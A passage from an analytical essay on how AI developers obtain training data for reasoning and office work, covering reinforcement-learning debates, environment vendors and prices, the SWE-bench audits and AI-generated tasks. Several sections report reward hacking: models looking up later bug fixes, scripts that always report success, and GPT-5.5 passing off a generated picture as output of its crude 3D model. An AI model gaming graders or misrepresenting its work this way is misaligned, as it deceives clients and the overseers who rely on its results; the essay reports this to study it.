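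Anyone who believed in 2021 that nobody could make data for original intellectual work has to explain these results, but outsiders can't trace them to particular data. For the October release, OpenAI published ten of its prompts, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and figures for attempts and computing power, but did not disclose what the model had trained on. The training data could have been contest problems with known answers, research papers turned into exercises, proofs that hired mathematicians wrote or graded, or all of these.

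Professionals who use a model all day leave a record of expert work that its developer would otherwise have to commission. A dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof raised the possibility that developers train on such records. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked with Alpöge on closely related problems for almost a year, and they had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions, the company said the model had not looked up user data but did not answer about training. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company denies any ties to the pair's research. OpenAI also said at first that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of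 its products had helped to improve its models. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that private work had trained the model behind the proof.

### Does practice add abilities or bring them out?

Some researchers think this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already have found. If so, verifiable rewards help the model use what it learned in pretraining but don't expand the range of problems it can solve. The model would then remain unable to solve problems in a field that the web covers badly, however many tasks developers wrote.

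Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025. They gave models up to several hundred attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure known as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the pretrained models they came from when given one attempt, but worse when given many. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version did. The training had made good solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of approaches the model tried.

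The same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues got a stranger result when they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math model with meaningless rewards. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose by 29.1 points when the rewards were correct and by 21.4 points when they were random. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, but they seem to have strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning by writing out computer code. Meaningless rewards mostly failed to improve models from other developers. Qwen was also a poor choice for the experiment because it had almost certainly seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could complete the rest word for word more than half the time.

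The pass@k result may also partly reflect lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts. This doesn't refute the Tsinghua study. That study also covered programming, where guessing doesn't help, and its researchers read a sample of the solutions by hand.

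Tasks that the starting model can't do provide better evidence that practice can add something. NVIDIA's ProRL project trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The range of solvable problems grew most where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests the range shrank, as in the Tsinghua study, which suggests that the two groups observed the same process on different kinds of problems.

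To control what the model knew beforehand, Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught the model each one separately. After reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, the model could solve problems that combined more. It could not do this when it was instead trained on its own correct solutions to the same problems. Reinforcement learning had taught the model a general way of combining functions, though the model had to know the individual functions first.

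Part of the disagreement is about when a model counts as already having an ability. A pretrained model gives every possible text some small probability, including a correct proof of any theorem. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If practice raises the rate per step to 90%, it will succeed about once in eight. The model could already do each step before the practice, but nobody could have used it to prove the theorem.

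So far, short training of small models on familiar mathematics mostly brings out abilities they already have, while longer training on unfamiliar tasks can combine existing skills into new ones. No published experiment has shown that training on pass-or-fail grades can teach a model a body of facts that pretraining left out. Whether the strongest models gain anything new from this training is an open question, because companies don't release the pretrained versions needed for comparison.

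Mathematicians' reactions to the October papers suggest that much can be achieved by combining known parts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite construction of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The construction and a paper he had co-written both turned up in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Mathematicians had not thought to apply the construction there, although it was already in the literature, so coverage was not the obstacle. The zeta paper, by its own description, makes two existing methods of comparison compatible, although it needed a new technique to do so.

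### How much a pass or fail teaches

Toby Ord's other objection, in his 2025 essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, is that reinforcement learning provides very little information for the amount of computation it uses. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. If the average token carries 2 bits of new information, a passage of 20,000 tokens carries 40,000 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 20,000 tokens of reasoning to receive a single pass or fail, which is one bit at most. Ord estimated that the shift to long reasoning tasks cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and he expected the inefficiency to get worse as tasks got longer.

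Dwarkesh Patel added that a grade provides at most one bit of information. It provides a full bit only if the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 2%, the average grade provides 0.14 bits, and at 0%, as with impossible tasks, it provides none.

The arithmetic is correct, but some bits are more useful than others. Most of what a model learns from a web page is about how the author phrased things, whereas a developer wants it to learn whether a proof works. It may not need many bits of that kind. John Schulman and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines trained a language model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which provides at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. They found that adjusting a small add-on of about 3 million parameters worked as well as adjusting all 8 billion. A model that improves this much from so little information must already have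 had most of the knowledge, which also bears on the previous dispute.

Once a model has found a solution, developers can also train that model or others on the full text, so that every token again provides a training signal and the expensive search doesn't have to be repeated. Barber and Denain report that companies feed successful attempts into an earlier stage of training for this reason. In earlier work by DeepSeek, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47% on the AIME after its own reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when it was trained instead to imitate solutions that R1 had written.

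Ord separately estimated that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computing power for a large gain, so he expected this source of progress to run out soon. By mid-2025 at least one company was using about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so further growth would add substantially to the total. The proofs of 2026 count against a general stall, but they are poor evidence of how much computing power progress requires. Pretraining, better tasks and longer thinking at the time of use may each have contributed, and OpenAI has not said how much computing power it used to train the model.

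### Whether the skill carries over

An environment builder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Published experiments partly support the claim about transfer. Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models in 2025 and found that most of those with large gains in mathematics gained little elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved it somewhat on other kinds of task, while imitating worked solutions often made it worse at them. So the learning method matters as well as the data, and many of the models they compared had learned by imitation.

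Transfer also depends on the model's pretraining text. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues assembled 92,000 checkable problems in six fields. Training on other fields helped with mathematics, programming and science, which are all common in that text. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only with training on those tasks. In a smaller experiment, Tian Xie and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,000 puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie. Its AIME score rose by 125% from a low base, and its score on an easier contest rose by 38%.

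None of these tests covers work like running a project or handling a client's accounts. They measure transfer from one kind of puzzle with a checkable answer to another, because researchers need a checkable answer to measure anything. This need also affects which mathematics problems are chosen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of unsolved problems that experts think would take them weeks to years. Its first set leans towards combinatorics and number theory, where Epoch AI found the most problems that a program could verify. Verification by program matters because grading an ordinary mathematics paper is slow and people often get it wrong.

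Developers picked mathematics and code first because they were easy to grade, so success there is subject to the selection bias described earlier. Very low success rates are also acceptable in mathematics, because a problem's statement contains everything the solver needs, an attempt affects nothing outside the computer, and one correct proof settles the problem permanently. In a search described in MICDE's *Scientific Challenge Atlas*, AI resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars a problem. OpenAI's October model had results on about 9% of the problems it tried, and the other 3,600 or so attempts used only computing power. Failures do more harm in programming, because a badly designed program can still pass its tests, and someone then has to maintain it. In accounting, getting 9% of the books right would be useless without a quick way to tell which 9% were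 right.

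## Paid experts and simulated workplaces: what rising spending has bought

Developers who wanted models to do office work lacked the stock of problems with known answers that they had in mathematics. Companies rarely publish the spreadsheets behind a takeover or the messages behind an expense claim, so developers began paying people to build simulated offices and create the work done in them.

This spending is the closest thing so far to a test of the effort view. The buyers are rich, the vendors use known methods, and several benchmarks now measure how well models do office work. But the test has a serious flaw, because the buyers were also increasing their computing power and changing their training methods.

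### What the vendors sell

The most visible products are copies of workplace software. The New York start-up Deeptune builds simulated spreadsheets and customer databases in which a model can make mistakes without affecting anything real. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Deeptune had copied hundreds of business applications by July 2026, when Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI, bought it.

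A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model uses a copy of Airbnb to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. In another, it uses a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, which financial traders use to look up data, to work out the five-year growth rates of a list of companies. A program then compares the model's answer with the correct one. Vendors also combine several copies to make the work more realistic. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a programming task in which the model receives a chat message halfway through, asking it to change the feature it is building.

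Software engineers build the simulated workplaces, but people from each profession usually write the tasks. An accountant or a doctor describes a piece of work, writes the expected solution and decides how to score an attempt. If the work has no single right answer, the expert writes a rubric, a list of points a grader should look for. For a memo about an office lease, a rubric might give two points for finding the clause that lets the tenant leave early and one for stating the notice period correctly, and deduct a point for citing a clause that doesn't exist. A language model can then apply the rubric to thousands of memos.

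Vendors also sell expert demonstrations, which are useful where a good example is easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build, since a model can imitate a single good example. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies trailing the leaders tend to prefer demonstrations because reinforcement learning is hard to run on a large scale.

Programming tasks are cheaper to find, because public software projects keep records of their bugs, fixes and accompanying tests. Most of these records are unusable. One public effort to turn them into tasks started with 450,000 proposed code changes and kept 21,336, or about 5%. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed after it, and nothing else broke. Private code is scarcer, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just to turn their code into tasks.

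### Prices and budgets

Barber and Denain published their interviews in January 2026, the same month that Kourabi and Patel described the market. Their reports give these prices:

| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as the chat program Slack | about $300,000 |
| Task with its grader | mostly $200 to $2,000 |
| Unusually complex programming task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
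| Exclusive use of a task or environment | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

Developers pay for a copied website once and reuse it for later models. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. At $20,000 each, 300 would have cost about $6 million, which is very little for a company of its size. Tasks account for more of the spending because a model stops learning from a task once it nearly always passes, so developers need new ones.

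Training a model on a task can also cost more than buying the task. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each one. By that estimate, a faulty task bought for $200 wastes twelve times its price in computing. Mechanize has an interest in persuading customers to pay for quality, and Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that computing for a hard programming task cost only $10 to $1,000. Even so, both estimates imply that a buyer can reasonably spend hundreds of dollars on making sure a task is sound.

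In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would buy a million tasks at $1,000 each. OpenAI was expected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The two figures come from different companies, but they suggest that AI companies spend about a twentieth as much on environments as on computing.

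Vendors' revenue shows that spending has risen. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. The company expected a rate of $2.8 billion by the end of the year. Kourabi and Patel put the revenue of Surge, an older competitor, at close to $1 billion a year in January.

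In 2021, when no such industry existed, Kokotajlo calculated that a company could afford to hire 2,000 professionals for five years at $100,000 a year each. The total would be $1 billion, a tenth of the cost of a $10 billion training run. That would buy 10,000 person-years of work, five times what Cyc used in four decades.

The industry has now passed this figure. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts, or about $1.3 billion a year at the June rate. That is enough to employ some 13,000 people at the salary Kokotajlo assumed. Mercor alone could pay for more expert work in a year than he had budgeted for five years, although it divides that work among several customers. The share was also roughly right, since a twentieth of computing costs is even easier to afford than a tenth.

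Kokotajlo was right that companies could and would pay for data on this scale, but he wanted the money spent on one transformative task, and developers have spread it over dozens of professions. His calculation also leaves out the harder part of greghb's objection, which was whether anyone would know what to ask the 2,000 professionals to do. Foody's answer in July was that a model can now learn "almost any task that can be clearly defined and scored", so the shortage is of places to practise. Foody sells such places, so he has a commercial interest in this view, and his claim doesn't cover the work greghb had in mind, which can't be clearly defined and scored.

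### Cheating, quality control and lost customers

Most of the people Barber and Denain interviewed ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good task. A programming model, for example, may search the web for the solution. If the builder has left the project's full history on the machine, the model can also look up the later version in which a human fixed the bug. Graders rarely work the first time, and one founder said checking them takes many rounds. Reward hacking was still a leading concern in 2026, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

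Vendors can find experts more easily than they can manage them. They have to keep contractors motivated and make sure they aren't handing the work to a language model. If they are, the buyer pays an expert's price for text that a model wrote. One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality. Website copies also suffer from poor quality control. A researcher at a leading AI company complained that many vendors have an AI model generate a buggy site and do little checking, so a large number of useless environments are on sale.

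A model that practises on a buggy copy of a program could learn something false. For instance, it might learn that an unresponsive button is broken, when in the real program it would mean the model had skipped a step. Nobody has shown that this happens on a large scale, but the risk is one reason a million tasks of unknown quality may be worth less than 100,000 good ones.

Buyers have also dropped vendors for reasons unrelated to quality. Scale AI had led the industry, with revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of the company in 2025, other developers largely stopped using it, because Meta might learn from their purchases what data they most wanted, and so what their models couldn't yet do.

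Mercor then lost Meta as a customer. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, attributes this to a security breach in March. Meta had not resumed work with Mercor by late July.

These losses hurt the vendors but didn't leave buyers short of data for long. Surge, Mercor and others took over much of Scale AI's business, and by January 2026 more than 35 start-ups were selling environments. Most had fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Anthropic appears to encourage new vendors. Kourabi and Patel think it works with more than a dozen, is often a new vendor's first customer, and hopes competition will lower prices. OpenAI has been building its own team of experts to avoid paying vendors' margins.

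Developers outside the United States can buy much the same products. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge sells to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments these companies bought explain a large part of the improvement in their models. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor is also seeking Chinese customers and plans to open an office in Asia next year. All this looks like an ordinary industry with a supply problem, as the effort view predicts.

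Spending has been less effective at getting permission to use real websites and products. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site, and Google has made it harder to collect data from products such as Gmail. A developer can train a model on a copy of a shopping site, but the real site may still block it.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

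The tasks that developers buy are private, but outsiders can inspect public benchmarks of the same form. The best known, SWE-bench Verified, turned out to have many faults. It contains 500 programming problems drawn from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a bug and a copy of the code, and hidden tests are then run on the result. OpenAI released the collection in 2024 as a repaired version of an earlier one. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove the faulty ones.

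OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was because of the models or the problems. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems they reviewed.

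The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. One problem was to make a diagram-drawing tool read the type labels in Python code. The hidden tests tried to load a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.

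There are about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved without already knowing the answer, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best model's score. But models could score higher by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some of the original fixes or descriptions, which they must have seen in training.

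OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents found 200 broken problems, and a separate group of engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the problems are sound, so at least 7.7 percentage points of that score must come from broken ones. Some of the broken problems have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes.

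In training, faults like these would distort what the model learns as well as its score. If a few attempts happen to use the name get_annotation, reinforcement learning strengthens those and weakens equally good solutions that use a different name. It also strengthens incomplete work if the tests are too weak to catch it. Having six engineers check each problem is also expensive for a task that might sell for $500.

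The audits support a moderate version of the effort view. Checks by three experts missed faults that more labour later found, and OpenAI reports that AI agents now make the search much cheaper. OpenAI says the faults arose because programmers had written the tests to check their own changes, often after long discussions that the model never sees. Tasks that experts write specifically for models should avoid that problem, but they cost more.

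### Scores on office work

OpenAI's GDPval is a test built by the kinds of experts that developers hire for training. It has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, written with professionals averaging 14 years' experience. A model might have to prepare a tax return for an invented person or make slides for a resort's adviser. Experts compare its work with a human professional's. According to Kourabi and Patel, GPT-5.2's work matched or beat the professional's in about 71% of comparisons in January 2026.

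According to the same report, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, so the improvement over those 18 months came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. It used far more computing power for reinforcement learning and bought far more data for it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the computing power.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, made up of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, music and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts them at more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and nearly $600 per project. A model's score is the share of projects for which human judges think a paying client would accept the model's work as at least equal to the professional's.

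When the index came out in late 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the newest model. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) compares this with 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In about a year, the number of projects the best system finished acceptably rose from 6 to about 99 out of 240.

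That rise counts against the expectation that progress on practical work would stall, but training data does not account for all of it. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The Center says the critic improved results because models tend to rate their own work too highly.

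No one outside Anthropic knows whether the model had practised on similar projects. Kourabi and Patel say that spending on fields such as photography, music and design had picked up by January. If Anthropic bought many tasks in animation and architecture, the score shows that buying tasks in a field improves a model's work there. If it bought mostly spreadsheet and coding tasks, the score shows that a good deal of what the model learned from them transferred to other fields, and developers may have to buy tasks for far fewer skills than people are paid for.

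The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with a model that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The Center adjusted the model until its results matched the human verdicts on earlier systems, where people had passed 3.3% of projects. But the model passed far too many projects from two newer systems. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.33%.

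Even if the judge accepted everything that people accepted, people had rejected about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed. In one of them, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from that model. A judge can notice this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, which current systems do poorly. The judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order, which is enough for comparing them, but as a grader in training it would have rewarded faked pictures.

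High scores on these tests would still not mean that models could take over the jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. In each task, the client has already decided what to ask for and gathered the files. Someone doing the job has to work out what the client wants, remember what went wrong last time and deal with colleagues.

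The tests also miss most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public benchmarks with an official list of the things American workers do. The benchmarks cover 924 of the list's 18,797 activities, or about 5%. They reach 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among doctors, nurses and other health practitioners. Mercor sells benchmarks and profits from finding gaps, but one would expect this pattern if developers began with the work they knew best.

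### Patel's dilemma

Some observers think the purchases themselves are a bad sign. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, training them in advance on Excel and web browsers is pointless, and if they won't, general AI is not close. A person doesn't have to rehearse every program they might use before starting work.

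Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification was a standard problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has a hundred other small jobs that change from day to day. Nobody would build a training set for each of these jobs, and an employee is valuable because they can do them without one.

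Patel considers two replies. One is that companies need this clumsy training only to build an automated AI researcher, and that millions of copies of it will then discover how to learn properly. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need to make consultants' slides, so companies that pay to train models to make them must expect those models to keep learning poorly.

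The other reply is that training a skill once and copying it is cheaper than having each copy learn it again. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on knowledge of a particular company.

Patel's inference from the purchases is weaker than his point about jobs. A company that sells models to accountants this year can earn back the cost of accounting training tasks in months. Buying them would make sense even if the company expected models to learn on the job by 2028, and more sense if it was unsure. The purchases show that models don't learn well enough on the job now, which nobody disputes, but they are weak evidence of how long that will last. Patel himself expected the ability to improve gradually and to reach human level in another five to ten years.

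Patel quotes Beren Millidge, who compares the new industry to the expert systems of the 1980s, for which specialists wrote down their knowledge as rules. The comparison is partly fair, since both approaches depend on experts going through a field piece by piece. But a payroll task, unlike a rule in Cyc, doesn't have to be consistent with the others, so thousands of people can write tasks at once. The trained model combines what it learns from them without anybody specifying how.

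In a reply to Millidge, a commenter on the LessWrong forum suggested that AI companies might automate most jobs within about a decade by adding skills piecemeal, even if their models still learned far less efficiently than people. The companies find a valuable skill that their models lack, build tasks that teach it, include them in the next big training run, and start again. Three things could speed this up. Models already improve at some things they haven't practised, as Claude apparently did at the game *Pokémon*, so each new skill may need less training than the last. AI can take over part of the work of building tasks. And if AI speeds up research, a better way of learning may arrive in years instead of decades. The commenter gave this view substantial weight without being sure of it, and wanted someone to estimate the cost of giving every major job the attention that mathematics and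 programming have had.

Public figures allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to build training tasks for every occupation. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 programming tasks taken from GitHub. If each of the 923 occupations on the official American list needed as many, at $1,000 a task, the tasks would cost about $23 billion, with a range from under $5 billion to $46 billion at the usual prices. Training on all of them at Mechanize's figure would add about $55 billion. OpenAI alone planned to spend $19 billion on computing for research in a year, and the industry could spread the cost over several years. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Many of these occupations involve physical work, which software can't simulate cheaply, and DeepSeek's model had also been trained on an enormous amount of code.

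The estimate also leaves out what Patel cares about most, because it counts the cost of each occupation once, not once per employer. Mercor agrees with him about the problem. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that professional work requires knowing both how a task gets done and how a specific company does it, and that an agent that lacks either will fail in real use. Mercor's remedy is to build a benchmark from each customer's own work, then train a model to do well on it.

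Patel thinks building a training process for every small part of a job costs more than it saves. Mercor has raised $750 million partly on the expectation that it can profitably do something similar for whole companies. It forecasts that by 2028 start-ups and large businesses will bring it more revenue than model developers do. If that happens, firm-specific training will have proved to be another thing money can buy. Patel's case will look much stronger if customers try the service and leave.

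Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that any number of separate tasks adds up to a job, because a project is more than a bundle of tasks. Patel has a related worry that the list of tasks may be incomplete. He writes that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Researchers have repeatedly solved what they thought was the last obstacle, such as general understanding or reasoning, and then found others. Ngo made the same point about lists of training tasks, and Patel has five more years of evidence for it. The effort view could still be right, provided that each newly discovered gap costs less to fill than the one before.

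### How much depends on the experts

Greenblatt has twice argued against giving purchased data too much credit. In 2025, he doubted that better environments would cause a jump in progress, because improvements in environments had probably already driven a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend consists of many separate improvements, each of which feels like a breakthrough to the people who make it. Progress would slow without the next improvement in environments, so that improvement maintains the trend rather than accelerating it.

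Greenblatt argued that even if companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, doing more would add little overall, because the extra people and money would come from other work that was nearly as useful. He allowed that environments might turn out to be a much better use of resources than everything else, but saw no public evidence of that.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months. It is hard to tell whether this is the jump he thought unlikely, because scores on a single test often rise steeply in the middle of its range, when many projects are just within reach. His forecast was also about overall progress, mainly in programming.

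In 2026, after appearing on Patel's podcast, he estimated that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on having human experts write or label individual pieces of data. He pointed out that companies spend much more on researchers and computing power for experiments. He also thinks that most labelling requires decent judgement more than knowledge the model lacks, and that skills carry over. Anthropic did not seem to be hiring large numbers of mathematicians or security experts, yet its models kept improving in both fields.

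Mercor's revenue is compatible with this, because even a modest gain can be worth that much to the companies paying for it. Suppose the limit would slow progress by 20%, so that removing it would make progress 25% faster. If a company with a computing budget of $19 billion could get that speedup by raising its spending on experts from $100 million to $1 billion, its costs would rise by less than 5%, which any company in a close race would pay.

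His evidence on transfer is harder to assess because companies hide what they train on. Anthropic may have bought mathematics problems from vendors without hiring any mathematicians. Kourabi and Patel report that the OpenAI model that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad benefited from large amounts of mathematics and code data.

Greenblatt's limit of $100 million a year would also still pay for 100,000 tasks at $1,000 each, four times as many as DeepSeek used for programming. The limit would apply only to payments for individual pieces of data, not to research on how to make data. He credits most of the improvement in environments to that research and to better AI models, which can do more of the work of building environments.

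## Environments written by AI models

Expert-made tasks usually cost hundreds of dollars each, so the effort view would look much stronger if AI models could write good ones themselves. Sceptics doubt that a model can write good tasks for work it doesn't yet understand. Since late 2025, several research groups have built task generators and tested models trained on the tasks they produce.

### From a seed to a training task

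*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) describes a complete pipeline for tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a terminal. The pipeline starts from a seed, which is an existing task made up of an instruction, data files, a reference solution, tests, and an isolated machine to run everything on. The model being trained attempts the seed several times to measure its pass rate.

The pipeline then chooses how to rewrite the seed. The new task can be harder, easier, or different but about as hard, and it can either go deeper into the same problem or move sideways to a related one. For each of these six options, software predicts the new pass rate p and computes

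score = exp(−(p − 0.5)² / 0.08).

The score is highest for a task that the model would pass half the time. Suppose it passes the seed task 80% of the time. Wu and colleagues assume that a deeper, harder version lowers the pass rate by 25 percentage points, to 55%, which scores 0.97. A harder version that moves sideways lowers it to about 64% and scores 0.79, and a different task of the same difficulty scores only 0.32. The pipeline therefore chooses the deeper version. The 25-point drop is a guess used to rank the options, so the real task may turn out easier or harder.

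A language model then rewrites all five parts together, because the old tests would check the wrong thing if only the instruction changed. Software builds the machine, runs the model's solution, and keeps the task only if the solution passes the tests. About half of the candidates pass. Each task that passed took fewer than 29,000 tokens to produce, or less than 30 cents at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

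Wu and colleagues made 100 tasks this way and used them to train a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with reinforcement learning. The model's score on a set of terminal tasks rose from 40.0% to 49.2%. Training on the same number of tasks from simpler recipes, which rewrite every seed the same way regardless of pass rate, produced scores between 43.2% and 46.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on generated tasks, and matching them to the learner added a little more. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the 100 unmodified seeds, so it doesn't show whether rewriting them was worthwhile.

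### Tasks from old bug fixes

The largest open pipeline relies more on work people have already done. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) processed about 572,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, from public Python projects. Each had to include a written description of the problem and change the program itself, since a pull request that changed only the tests would leave nothing to fix.

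Four AI agents work on each pull request. One reads the project's documentation to find out how to install and test the program. Another writes the instructions for building the isolated machine, and a third writes the test script, adding tests where the programmer left none. Software then does the usual check by running the tests before and after applying the programmer's fix. The fourth agent reads the logs for signs of cheating, such as a script that always reports success, and sends mistakes back to the agent that made them. Running on 64 machines for about two weeks, the system built 45,320 environments from 12,800 projects.

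Construction cost $891,000, or about $20 per environment, but many of the environments were of little use. One description asked for a check of a full identifier, but the tests accepted its first seven characters. Another named the file to edit and the text to change. To find tasks of suitable difficulty, Fu and colleagues had the Chinese model GLM-4.7 attempt each one four times, and kept those it solved once or twice. This filtering cost another $576,000 and left about 9,000 environments, which therefore cost about $163 each in total. That is only slightly less than the $200 at which human-made tasks start, though it also covers some 13,000 successful attempts to learn from.

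They then trained older Qwen models to imitate those attempts, without reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.2% when trained on an earlier public collection of about 19,000 tasks. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the scores were 66.0% and 63.4%. Since the models were imitating GLM-4.7, some of what they learned came from that model and not from the environments.

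Fu and colleagues also report that scores rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps, with no sign of levelling off. Five passes through 13,000 attempts, in batches of 128, make about 508 steps, which is roughly where the curves end. The rise may therefore come largely from repeated training on the same attempts, so it is weak evidence that another 45,000 environments would help as much. Combining the new tasks with the earlier collection tests this more directly. With the same agent software, the combination raised the larger model's score from 66.0% to 68.0% but lowered the smaller model's from 62.4% to 61.4%.

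Companies do similar work on a large scale but release little of it. Fu and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an example of a developer with a large, closed pipeline. The largest collection they list has 100,000 tasks, of which about 20,000 are public. Customers' complaints show that vendors also sell AI-written websites. This evidence makes it very likely that leading developers train on such environments, but it doesn't show what share of their tasks models write or how much those tasks contribute.

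### Rebuilding existing software

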